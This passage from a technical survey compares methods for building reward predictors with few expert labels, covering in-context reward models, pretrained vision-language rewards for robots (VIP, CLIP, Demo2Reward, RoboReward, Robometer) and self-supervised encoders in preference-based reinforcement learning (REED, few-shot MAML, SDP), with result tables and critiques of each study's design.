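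Researchers can test whether the examples matter by reversing their labels. Hong and colleagues gave ICRM examples in which the harmful or dishonest response was marked as better. With enough examples, it followed the reversed standard on up to 89% of new comparisons. Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style and labeled three examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated agents trained with their labels 3.72 on average, and agents trained with the reversed labels 1.56.

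The examples clearly affect the reward, but reversing the preference is a weak test of whether a model can learn something new from them. A model that can already distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones only has to infer which kind the expert prefers.

Hong and colleagues also reversed only some of the examples. ICRM then followed the reversed standard on roughly the same share of new comparisons, with an average gap of about 8 percentage points when the prompt contained 64 examples. This is useful if the mixture reflects a real division of opinion. But if the expert mislabels 10% of the examples, ICRM might reproduce the mistakes, whereas a conventional predictor would tend to average them out.

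The results by subject suggest that examples mostly help the model choose which criteria to apply. Going from 1 example to 64 raised ICRM's accuracy by 22 points on chat but by only 5 on code. Its accuracy on code reached 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Examples can show that the expert wants correct programs, but they apparently do little to help the model tell whether a program is correct.

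Language models also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs of the well-known games, the benefit of naming an objective shrank from 48 points to 36. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard versions. Sapora and colleagues invented some BabyAI levels to rule out memorization. On one, which involves opening a matching door, policies trained on GRACE's code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward. On another, both sets of policies succeeded 9% of the time.

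A stronger test would use an arbitrary criterion that no model could have learned in pretraining, like the random order of symbols that Askell and colleagues used for preference pretraining. None of these experiments used one. The nearest case is a rule in the Ultimatum Game to reject any offer below 60%, which turns down even an equal split. GPT-3 did about as well as the small network after ten examples, but the rule is very simple, since the small network could learn it from scratch with ten labels.

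Accuracy also depends on the prompt. For the stubborn style, GPT-3's accuracy was 97% with the original prompt. It averaged 91% when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", and 93% when they changed the example negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered the average most, to 79%. An expert who has time for only a few examples should therefore explain each verdict, even though this takes longer than recording a yes or no.

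The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them. ICRM's accuracy on chat had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across the four random draws with one example, and 3.0 points with 64 examples. When GPT-4 writes reward code, even a correct example can make the code worse. Showing GPT-4 an expert's code for a different task helped with lifting a cube, because GPT-4 copied the code's division into approaching, grasping and lifting. For opening a door, it led GPT-4 to leave out the term for how far the door had moved, and the policy learned less well.

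The builder of the cup predictor can check for these problems without retraining anything. They could put 8 of the 40 verdicts in the prompt, compare the model's answers with the other 32, and repeat the test with different examples and with none. If the answers agree with the expert equally well without examples, the model already had a suitable criterion, and the builder can use all 40 verdicts to measure its errors.

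## Experiments with pretrained image and video models in robotics

On a physical robot, a reward predictor usually has to recognize success from camera images, so it can build on a pretrained image or video model. Some of the predictors below use no target labels. Others use a few demonstrations or a few minutes of labeled footage, and the largest ones first train on tens of thousands of scored episodes from other robots.

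### Distance to a goal image

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, let the user specify a task with a picture of the finished result. Their encoder, VIP, learned from first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks and never saw a robot. If h is the encoder's feature vector for an image, the reward for one step is

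reward = ‖h(current) − h(goal)‖ − ‖h(next) − h(goal)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two vectors. For the cup task, an engineer would photograph the cup on the shelf. If one movement reduces the distance to that photograph from 5 to 4.6, it earns a reward of 0.4. Moving back costs the same amount, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

This works only if distance in feature space tracks progress on the task. VIP's pretraining treats the last frame of each clip as a goal and trains the encoder so that the distance to it reflects the number of steps left. For consecutive frames, the distance should be roughly

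distance now = 1 + γ × distance one step later

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that steps far in the future count for less. The loss does not involve the person's movements, so the videos need no labels of any kind.

In a simulated kitchen, a planner that searched for actions with high VIP reward completed about 30% of tasks, and a larger search raised this to 44%. With rewards from other image encoders, a larger search often made the results worse, which suggests that the planner was exploiting errors in those rewards.

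Ma and colleagues also tested VIP on a real robot arm, using about 20 demonstrations per task to train the policy but not the reward. Plain imitation weights every demonstrated movement equally, while the reward-weighted version gives more weight to movements with high reward. The table gives success rates in percent over ten attempts. R3M is an encoder trained on the same video collection and on written descriptions of the videos.

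| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place a melon | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The two VIP policies used the same features and demonstrations, so the rise in average success from about 33% to 85% came from the reward. R3M's weaker results show that human video alone does not guarantee a good reward, because the training objective also matters.

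Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder with VIP's objective on only the twenty demonstrations for each task. The resulting policies failed every attempt, and the robot's safety system usually stopped them. Twenty demonstrations were evidently too few. However, the policies also took the encoder's features as input and failed even when trained without the reward, so this control does not show how much pretraining improved the reward.

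A goal image also includes details the expert may not care about, such as which cup is on the shelf or where the arm comes to rest.

### Similarity to a sentence

A sentence can leave such details out. CLIP, the model that Li and colleagues used to rank damaged captions, turns images and texts into vectors in the same space. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the vector w of a sentence describing the goal:

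reward = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

In 2023, researchers used this reward to train a simulated humanoid, with one sentence per task and no reward labels. It learned to kneel, do the splits, sit in the lotus position, stand up and raise its arms. It did not properly learn to stand on one leg, cross its arms or put its hands on its hips, which the researchers attributed to the limited abilities of the CLIP models. They compared model sizes only on kneeling, which the humanoid learned only with the largest public CLIP model. People still had to judge the trained humanoid's performance because these tasks have no true reward.

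Much of an image vector describes things unrelated to the task, such as the background. The researchers addressed this with goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second, neutral sentence that describes the scene without the goal. The line through the two sentence vectors runs from "a humanoid" to a humanoid doing the task. The method replaces v with

(1 − α)v + α × (projection of v onto the line)

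With α = 0 the reward is unchanged, and with α = 1 it depends only on the position along the line. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill, the unregularized CLIP reward was highest at the right place but uneven elsewhere. Regularization and rendering the scene with realistic textures each made it smoother.

### Correcting a reward with known symmetries

An engineer often knows that certain images should receive the same reward, even without knowing what that reward is. A pole that tilts 15 degrees to the left, for example, is as far from balanced as one that tilts 15 degrees to the right. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, use such knowledge to fine-tune a CLIP reward. One of their two losses is

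loss = β × (spread of rewards across equivalent images) − (1 − β) × (spread across images that should differ)

where the spread is the standard deviation and β is 0.5. The second term keeps the model from giving every image the same reward. The other loss asks rewards to change in proportion to the state of the simulator, so it needs more than images. Training changes only LoRA corrections with 180,000 weights, about 0.2% of the model.

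Fine-tuning brought the rewards closer to the true ones in all four simulated tasks. The EPIC distance, which ignores differences between reward functions that do not affect which policy is best, fell from 0.43 to 0.28 for balancing a pole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for reaching with a robot arm. When the researchers instead trained the same LoRA weights on preference comparisons, they needed from about 670 comparisons, for the car on the hill, to 13,500, for the robot arm, to match the policies from structure-aware fine-tuning.

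Koussios and colleagues achieved these savings with a CLIP model they had already fitted to each task's true reward until it could partly solve the task. Those reward values count as target labels, so the method did not start from zero labels. When the starting model was too poor, the method no longer produced a working policy. The results therefore support using symmetries to clean up a roughly correct reward, but they do not show that symmetries can replace the expert.

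### Three to ten demonstrations

A vision-language model can also classify a video of a robot as a success or a failure, but its output depends on how the instruction describes success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model frozen and uses demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. Its method, Demo2Reward, used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot.

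Each demonstration provides many labeled examples. A 100-step demonstration gives 100 clips, each running from the start to a different step. A clip counts as a success only if the task is complete by the end of the clip. If the task stays complete once finished, the expert has to mark only one moment per demonstration.

A Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights judges each clip from up to five frames. A second model then reads the instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and writes a new version. The new instruction replaces the old one if it has a higher value of

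(share of failures judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of successes judged correctly)

The low weight on successes makes the search avoid false positives, which can teach a policy to stop before the task is done. But it also gives a score of 1 to an instruction that always leads to the answer "no", and only 0.9995 to a far more useful one that accepts 1% of failures and recognizes 95% of successes. To avoid ending with a useless instruction, the researchers ran ten searches of 100 revisions for each task and kept the best result.

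The table shows how the answers changed, in percent of clips:

| Task | Failures accepted, before | Failures accepted, after | Successes recognized, before | Successes recognized, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Place a round nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

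The error rates come from the same clips that guided the search, so they could be higher on new episodes. Some of the missed successes are probably clips that end just after the task is complete. The final instruction for the can, for example, also requires the gripper to have let go and the arm to be still.

Other instructions describe the scene incorrectly, such as one that calls a blue stick red. The researchers ran the search three times for closing a box, and two of the instructions it produced require the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task. Policies trained with the three versions still did about equally well. The search apparently finds words that produce the right answers from this model in this scene, whether or not the words are true. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations and fail if the visual conditions change.

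Demo2Reward raised the success of simulated policies by up to 40% compared with the same model given the original instruction. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, it did about as well as a hand-written check of the arm's position. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was about 20% higher than with the original instruction. The demonstrations also helped train the policies, so the reward required little extra human work.

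On the two simulated tasks where the researchers tried it, showing the model a demonstration along with the original instruction made the policies worse. Using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model helped little and sometimes hurt performance.

### Five minutes of labeled images

A small classifier for a single task can also take little effort to train. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes and is equivalent to about ten attempts. The classifiers for inserting a memory card, a solid-state drive and a USB plug were 95% to 97% accurate.

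If the test images had the same mix, always answering "failure" would be 83% accurate, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Errors also add up when a classifier judges every moment of an attempt. If it mistook 3% of failure images for successes, and these mistakes were independent, it would report at least one false success in 95% of failed attempts with 100 images. Real mistakes cluster in similar images, so the true figure would be lower. Still, this buildup of errors explains why the operators collected extra examples of whatever the classifier got wrong.

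With these classifiers as the main reward, the robots learned to assemble furniture, install a timing belt and flip an object in a pan, all with a 100% success rate. Most policies took one to two and a half hours to train. People also provided 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and usually corrected the robot as it learned, so the classifiers only partly explain these results.

Luo and colleagues gave the policy an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They did not compare classifiers with and without pretraining, so the experiment does not measure how many labels pretraining saved. It does give other methods a practical baseline, because when the camera and task stay fixed, needing fewer labels saves at most five minutes of an operator's time. Pretraining is more useful when the tasks keep changing or when only a few experts can recognize success.

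### Scored episodes from other robots

A builder can also start from a model already trained to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 45,072 scored examples. Each model takes a video of an episode and the instruction as input, and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most of the source episodes were successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures. They kept the video of a success and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when the instruction was changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Another source, RoboArena, provided real successes and failures with human scores.

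The researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes with instructions that were not in the training data. The table shows the average distance from the correct score for some of them, so lower is better:

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
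| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The newest models compared date from December 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison between RoboReward and Qwen3-VL will stay useful longer, because it isolates the effect of the robot reward data. For the models with 8 billion weights, training on those data reduced the error by 25% on the whole benchmark but by only 9% on RoboArena. Much of the larger gain may come from learning to recognize artificial failures like those in the training data.

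GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution. The model had checked the artificial examples, and the people who verified the test set saw its reasoning before they accepted or rejected a score, so the test set could favor episodes that GPT-5 mini got right.

The artificial failures were essential. Without them, the 4-billion-weight model had an error of 1.450, worse than the 1.032 it had before any fine-tuning. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Training on demonstrations that all had a score of 5 probably taught it to score robots outside RoboArena too highly.

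Lee and colleagues then used the models to train a real arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 attempts:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgments | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward needed no target labels for this, while a person had to judge every training episode in the last row.

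Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model specially trained for robotics, made mistakes that a person could easily see. In one episode the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a 5. In another the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave a 2. In a third the monkey was still hanging above the towel when the model gave a 5.

The researchers asked the model to describe the same videos. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can in the background. But it wrongly wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle in the first video and that the monkey had been set down in the third. Its description of the second stopped before the drawer opened. The researchers suspect that for the first video, the model described a typical sequence of events instead of the actual one. The model had no target labels for either task, so these errors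 were inherited from pretraining.

When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward as the reward in simulation, their policies learned almost nothing, even with the scores scaled in other ways. The researchers suspect that RoboReward transfers poorly to simulated images because it was trained on real robots.

### Learning from failed episodes

Failed episodes are common in robotics, but few come with scores. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compare them with successes, which requires knowing only that the failure should rank lower. They trained a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion weights on more than a million episodes from people and 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate progress at each moment, detect success, and choose the better of two episodes. Other comparisons pair videos of two different tasks, or a video with a partly reversed copy in which the robot seems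 to undo its work.

To test adaptation, the researchers fine-tuned Robometer and the plain Qwen3-VL model on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 successful and failed episodes. In the table, "progress" is the correlation between reward and time in successful episodes. "Ranking" is 1 if the final rewards always rank better episodes above worse ones and about 0 if the rewards are unrelated to episode quality. The last column is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

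| Model | Fine-tuning on RoboFAC | Progress | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | None | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL | LoRA | 0.70 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | Full | 0.73 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| Robometer | LoRA | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Robometer | Full | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The plain model learned that reward should rise as a video goes on, but it gave failures almost the same final reward as successes. Without any fine-tuning, Robometer ranked episodes better than the plain model. Both models started from the same general pretraining, so the difference came from Robometer's earlier robot training. LoRA did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. RoboFAC is far larger than a set of 40 verdicts, so this experiment does not show how quickly Robometer adapts with so few verdicts.

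Another set of results separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. The test used 976 episodes, recorded at three universities, that none of the models had trained on. RoboReward's 4-billion-weight model had a ranking score of 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 with RoboReward's training data and 0.64 with its own. It scored 0.31 when the researchers trained it to predict progress but not to compare episodes, and left failed episodes out of the training data. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and then adding the failed episodes raised it to 0.64.

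On a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Neither model had labels from the target tasks. The comparison somewhat favors Robometer because the experiment also used the models to decide when an attempt had succeeded. Robometer was trained to detect success at each moment, while RoboReward was trained to score whole episodes.

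### A small frozen encoder

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frozen image features contain enough detail for a reward that changes at every step. The encoder is a small version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and has 21 million weights. It processes two camera views, and a trained head combines the features with a frozen encoding of the instruction. The head receives separate features for each small patch of the image because a single summary vector could lose the exact positions of the gripper and the object.

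The training data are 770 episodes from simulated tasks, with 169,018 distinct steps. The simulator provides the true reward at each step, so no person labels anything. Each task has an average of about 32 episodes and around 7,000 reward values, while the cup robot had 40 episodes and 40 verdicts. The head learns from pairs of steps with a loss similar to Bradley-Terry's.

On new episodes from the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for the largest differences. Krack and colleagues explain that two images can look nearly the same even though the reward has dropped sharply, for example when an object has just slipped from the gripper. They chose the best camera views and wording for each task, so accuracy could be lower for someone who has to choose these in advance.

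The result shows that a small frozen encoder can support a detailed reward when labels are plentiful. A builder with a good simulator could train a reward head like this in simulation and keep the expert's judgments for checking it on the real robot.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

General pretraining and robot reward data each explain part of these results. On the RoboReward benchmark, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. The plain Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights had an error of 0.892, and robot reward data lowered it to 0.665. On that assumption, general pretraining reduced the error slightly more than the robot data did. The robot data mattered far more on RoboFAC, where the plain model could barely separate success from failure even after fine-tuning.

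Neither experiment shows what would happen without general pretraining. Liang and colleagues tried to find out by training a network of 500 million weights on Robometer's data without a pretrained vision-language model, and its ranking score was 0.01. However, this network was also an eighth the size of Robometer and had a different design, so the lack of pretraining may not account for the whole gap between their scores.

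As with text reward models, a cleaner test would compare random and pretrained starting weights at the same numbers of target labels. In robotics, it would also need to include weights from general pretraining followed by training on robot reward data, and use one architecture for all three. The test episodes should come from a robot and tasks outside the source data and include failures that a policy actually produced. When the reward is used to train policies, the policy's encoder and demonstrations would also have to stay the same, because changes to either could improve the policy even if the reward were no better.

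The comparison should also count everything the expert provides, and minutes of expert time would be a more useful measure than the number of labels. Demo2Reward's three demonstrations, VIP's goal image and Luo and colleagues' 1,200 images take different amounts of work. The 1,200 images are also far from independent because neighboring frames look alike.

The owner of the cup robot can run a small version of this test by scoring the 40 judged episodes with Robometer and RoboReward, which are both public, and checking how often their scores match the expert's judgments. Comparing them with a small classifier trained on some of the episodes and tested on the rest would show whether the large models are worth using for this task.

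## Experiments with self-supervised encoders in simulated control

The encoders in the robot experiments learned from other people's photographs, videos and demonstrations. An agent that learns in a simulator also produces its own data, because every step records its state, its action and the next state. Generating hundreds of thousands of steps takes only computing time, and they show exactly the bodies and objects that the reward predictor will have to score.

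Most of the experiments below use preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy and the predictor learn together. The agent acts, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of its behavior, and the predictor learns from the comparisons. The policy then trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips. The teacher is usually a program that looks up the true reward of each clip, so the label counts apply to a teacher that never hesitates and rarely errs. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

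### Saving labels without a pretrained encoder

The usual baseline is PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021. Before the teacher answers any questions, PEBBLE pretrains the policy by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips already show varied behavior. PEBBLE also recomputes the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward predictor changes, so the policy can keep learning from old experience. The reward predictor itself is not pretrained, so it starts from random weights and learns its features only from the teacher's answers.

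SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, has the predictor label some comparisons itself. When the predictor is confident about which of two unlabeled clips is better, SURF adds that answer to the training data as a pseudo-label. It also makes new training examples by cropping labeled clips. Pseudo-labels make further use of what the predictor has already learned from the teacher, but they also add its mistakes to the training data when it is confident and wrong.

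### Predicting the next state

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, pretrain the reward predictor's own encoder. A conventional predictor scores each state and action separately, and nothing in its training shows it where an action leads. Their method, REED, works as follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each state, action and next state.
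2. One small network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the results into a feature vector z.
3. A simple map, such as a linear one, uses z to predict the features of the next state. Training brings this prediction closer to the features that the state encoder gives to the actual next state.
4. The teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips. REED trains three copies of the predictor and picks the pairs on which they disagree most.
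5. A linear head turns z into a reward, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits the predictor to the comparisons.
6. The policy trains on the new rewards, collects more experience, and the cycle repeats.

Two leg movements that both keep a walking robot upright lead to similar next states. The encoder should then give them similar features, so a comparison involving one movement also helps the reward predictor score the other. The encoder keeps learning from new experience and from the comparisons.

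REED has two versions, which differ in the loss for the third step. The distillation version uses

loss = −cos(predicted next features, actual next features)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An encoder that gives every state the same features would reach the lowest possible loss while learning nothing. The contrastive version avoids this failure by making the network pick the true next state out of a batch of candidates, which is impossible if they all have the same features.

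Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) report in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that REED cuts the number of labels needed tenfold. The table shows their results for three simulated bodies when the predictor received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images. A score of 1 means the policy collected as much true reward, averaged over training, as one trained on the true reward. Ranges cover the two versions of REED.

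| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | REED, 50 labels | REED, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.65–0.83 | 1.1 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.88–0.94 |

REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 only on the four-legged walker. Results at other label counts give a better estimate of how many labels REED saves. On the two-legged walker, PEBBLE scored 0.59 with 250 labels, so it needed between 250 and 500 to match REED with 50, or five to ten times as many. On the cheetah, PEBBLE scored 0.40 with 100 labels and 0.71 with 200, so it needed two to four times as many as REED. On the four-legged walker, it needed ten to twenty times as many. These figures are rough because each score is an average of ten runs that varied widely.

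The 2023 paper's main table lists 0.31 for the contrastive version on the four-legged walker with 50 labels. This is probably an error, since the paper's complete results and the 2022 paper both list 0.83.

With 50 labels, SURF scored 0.47 on the two-legged walker, 0.48 on the four-legged one and 0.55 on the cheetah. It scored higher than PEBBLE on all three but lower than REED. SURF and REED are compatible, so a predictor with a pretrained encoder could also train on pseudo-labels.

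Metcalf and colleagues also froze the finished reward predictor and trained a new policy on it from scratch. REED's rewards still produced better policies than PEBBLE's. This shows that the advantage did not come only from training the policy and predictor together, which matters to someone who wants to reuse a predictor.

### Where predicting the next state helped less

When the simulated teacher reversed 10% of its answers, REED's lead over PEBBLE with 50 labels fell from more than 0.4 to 0.22 on the two-legged walker and from at least 0.27 to less than 0.1 on the four-legged walker. The researchers describe REED's benefits as especially pronounced with incorrect labels, but in both of these comparisons its lead was smaller with them.

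The gains also depended on the policy's learning algorithm. With PrefPPO, which is closer to Christiano and colleagues' method, and 50 labels, REED raised the two-legged walker's score only from 0.51 to 0.58 and slightly lowered the cheetah's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the policy improving slowly, so that it keeps storing similar transitions and gives the encoder little variety to learn from. The cup robot's owner could train such an encoder on all 1,000 logged episodes, but near-identical attempts might cause the same problem. The researchers tested REED only on agents that kept collecting new experience.

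When the predictor worked from camera images, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three tasks. But both policies failed on the cheetah task, where REED scored at most 0.07 and PEBBLE at most 0.02. The result for the four-legged walker is more useful, with at least 0.53 for REED and 0.23 for PEBBLE.

The image experiments included a control for the effect of extra training on unlabeled data, in which the encoder learned to match altered copies of the same image instead of predicting the next state. On the two-legged walker with 50 labels, the control scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while REED scored 0.18 to 0.28. On the four-legged walker, the control scored 0.43, compared with 0.28 for PEBBLE and at least 0.53 for REED. Some of REED's gain over PEBBLE there came from having any self-supervised task, and the rest came from learning the consequences of actions.

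Results were weaker for a simulated arm in Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks. The distillation version often collapsed to nearly constant features because successive states looked alike. With 2,500 labels, the contrastive version raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49, but separating the state and action encoders without any self-supervised training raised it to 0.58. For sweeping an object into a hole, the contrastive version scored 0.21 and the separate encoders alone scored 0.33. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new network design does not explain REED's gains. That conclusion fits the results on the walking tasks but not on these two.

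### Learning to adapt from related tasks

An agent's own experience shows what its actions do, but not what people want. Preference comparisons from related tasks provide some information about what people want. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use these comparisons to find starting weights from which a reward predictor can adapt quickly to a new task.

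Ordinary pretraining would look for weights that fit all the old tasks at once. This works badly when tasks conflict, as opening and closing a drawer do. Hejna and Sadigh use MAML, a meta-learning method that minimizes the loss after adaptation:

total loss = Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i)

Here ψ stands for the starting weights, D_i for the comparisons from task i, L for the Bradley-Terry loss and α for the size of a training step. ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i) gives the weights after one step on task i. The model needs to score a task correctly only after a little training on that task's comparisons, not with the starting weights.

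Pretraining used ten Meta-World tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A new task required 200 comparisons for closing a window or door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping. These budgets are a twentieth of PEBBLE's. The resulting policies matched those trained on the true reward on every task except button pressing, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. With its full budget, PEBBLE did about as well as the new method.

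Pretraining used 10 × 25 × 6,000 = 1.5 million comparisons. The six new tasks needed 4,900 comparisons instead of about 98,000, an average saving of 15,500 per task. If people had to label the pretraining data too, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many comparisons as pretraining used. Here, existing reward functions supplied the pretraining labels, so people didn't have to.

The predictor also had to restart from its pretrained weights each time new answers arrived and adapt again using all the answers so far. Policies did worse when the predictor continued training from its latest weights. MAML pretraining had produced weights that were a good starting point for adaptation, and further training moves the predictor away from them.

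Human judges often saw no difference between the clips in a pair when the pairs were chosen by how much copies of a predictor disagreed about them. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip such pairs and chose more pairs at random. One experienced user then trained a robot arm to close a window with 64 questions, a task on which PEBBLE failed completely. In a door-closing task, which took 100 questions, pretraining seemed to hold the predictor back. In a simpler task with four users, the method worked well unless a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

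It is uncertain how different a new task can be before this kind of pretraining stops helping. In one test, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 1.5 meters per second after about 100 comparisons, but pretraining had covered ten other speeds, some slower and some faster. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very different from the pretraining tasks. This agrees with the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which a model cannot learn a feature from source tasks if none of them use it.

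### Labeling random behavior as bad

Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, needs no comparisons from other tasks. It relies on the fact that an agent acting at random almost never does anything useful. SDP records 50,000 random steps, labels them all with the lowest possible reward, and trains the predictor on these labels by regression. A few steps may deserve a higher reward, but the researchers found the resulting bias was small.

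A network could fit these labels by giving the lowest reward to everything, so it has little need to learn detailed features during pretraining. In the method's second phase, the policy trains briefly on the labeled random steps and then acts, so its behavior changes before the teacher sees any clips. The teacher therefore doesn't have to judge random movements that the predictor already scores low. In tests on a walking robot, the two phases together worked better than either alone, so the reward pretraining accounts for only part of the gain.

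Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. Steps from half-trained policies for a related task, such as standing instead of walking, worked about as well as random data from the task itself.

They also recruited 16 people, including three from outside computer science. Each participant trained one policy with SDP and one with PEBBLE, giving 40 answers per policy if the task was to swing up a pendulum, or 48 if it was to balance a pole on a cart. SDP did significantly better on both tasks. These are among the few results here that come from people giving a realistic number of labels, although both tasks are very simple.

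For the cup robot, the equivalent would be to record random arm movements and label them as failures. This would help the predictor reject useless behavior, but wouldn't help it tell a near miss from a success.

### Features from an agent that imitates people

To imitate people, an agent has to recognize the situations in which they act differently, and those distinctions may also matter for reward. Jelley, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), using the 3D video game Bleeding Edge. They trained a network with 103 million weights on 9,875 hours of human play to predict the player's next controller input from the screen. They then fine-tuned it on 300 recordings of players crossing an island to one of three launch pads.

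The reward predictor had to favor episodes that ended at one particular pad and, among episodes with the same kind of result, shorter ones. One version put a small nonlinear head on the imitation agent's features, and another put the same kind of head on random projections of the screen. The version with the agent's features was more accurate at every number of comparisons, and about 100 were enough for it to exceed 90% accuracy on new episodes.

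Jelley and colleagues formed every possible pair from a set of episodes. Fifteen episodes give 105 pairs, so 100 comparisons amount to ranking about 15 episodes, fewer than the 40 that the cup robot's expert judged. But random projections are a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include an encoder trained from scratch on the comparisons. The imitation agent had also seen 100 successful trips to each pad during fine-tuning, so its features probably already separated the three routes.

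Accurate rewards did not always lead to good policies. The agent learned to reach the left pad reliably, but without further help it reached the right pad only about 40% of the time after a day of training. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's trips to the right pad had begun at the starting points on the right side, so the reward model had almost no such successes to reinforce. Training the agent on the 20% of recorded episodes with the highest predicted rewards before starting reinforcement learning largely solved this problem.

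### Features for labeling old experience

Li and colleagues also tried a pretrained encoder with their exploring agent, which raises the predicted reward of unfamiliar situations. The agent has old robot recordings without rewards and must learn by trial and error which states are rewarded. In tasks with camera images, the recordings show only parts of the task, such as opening a drawer or taking a ball out of an open drawer, and the agent receives a reward only after combining them.

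The encoder comes from ICVF, a method that uses the old recordings to learn how easily an agent can get from one state to another. States that are a few movements apart get similar features, even if their images look different. The encoder's weights initialize the reward predictor and a second network that measures how unfamiliar a state is. The second network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the states the agent visits, so its errors stay large on states the agent hasn't seen.

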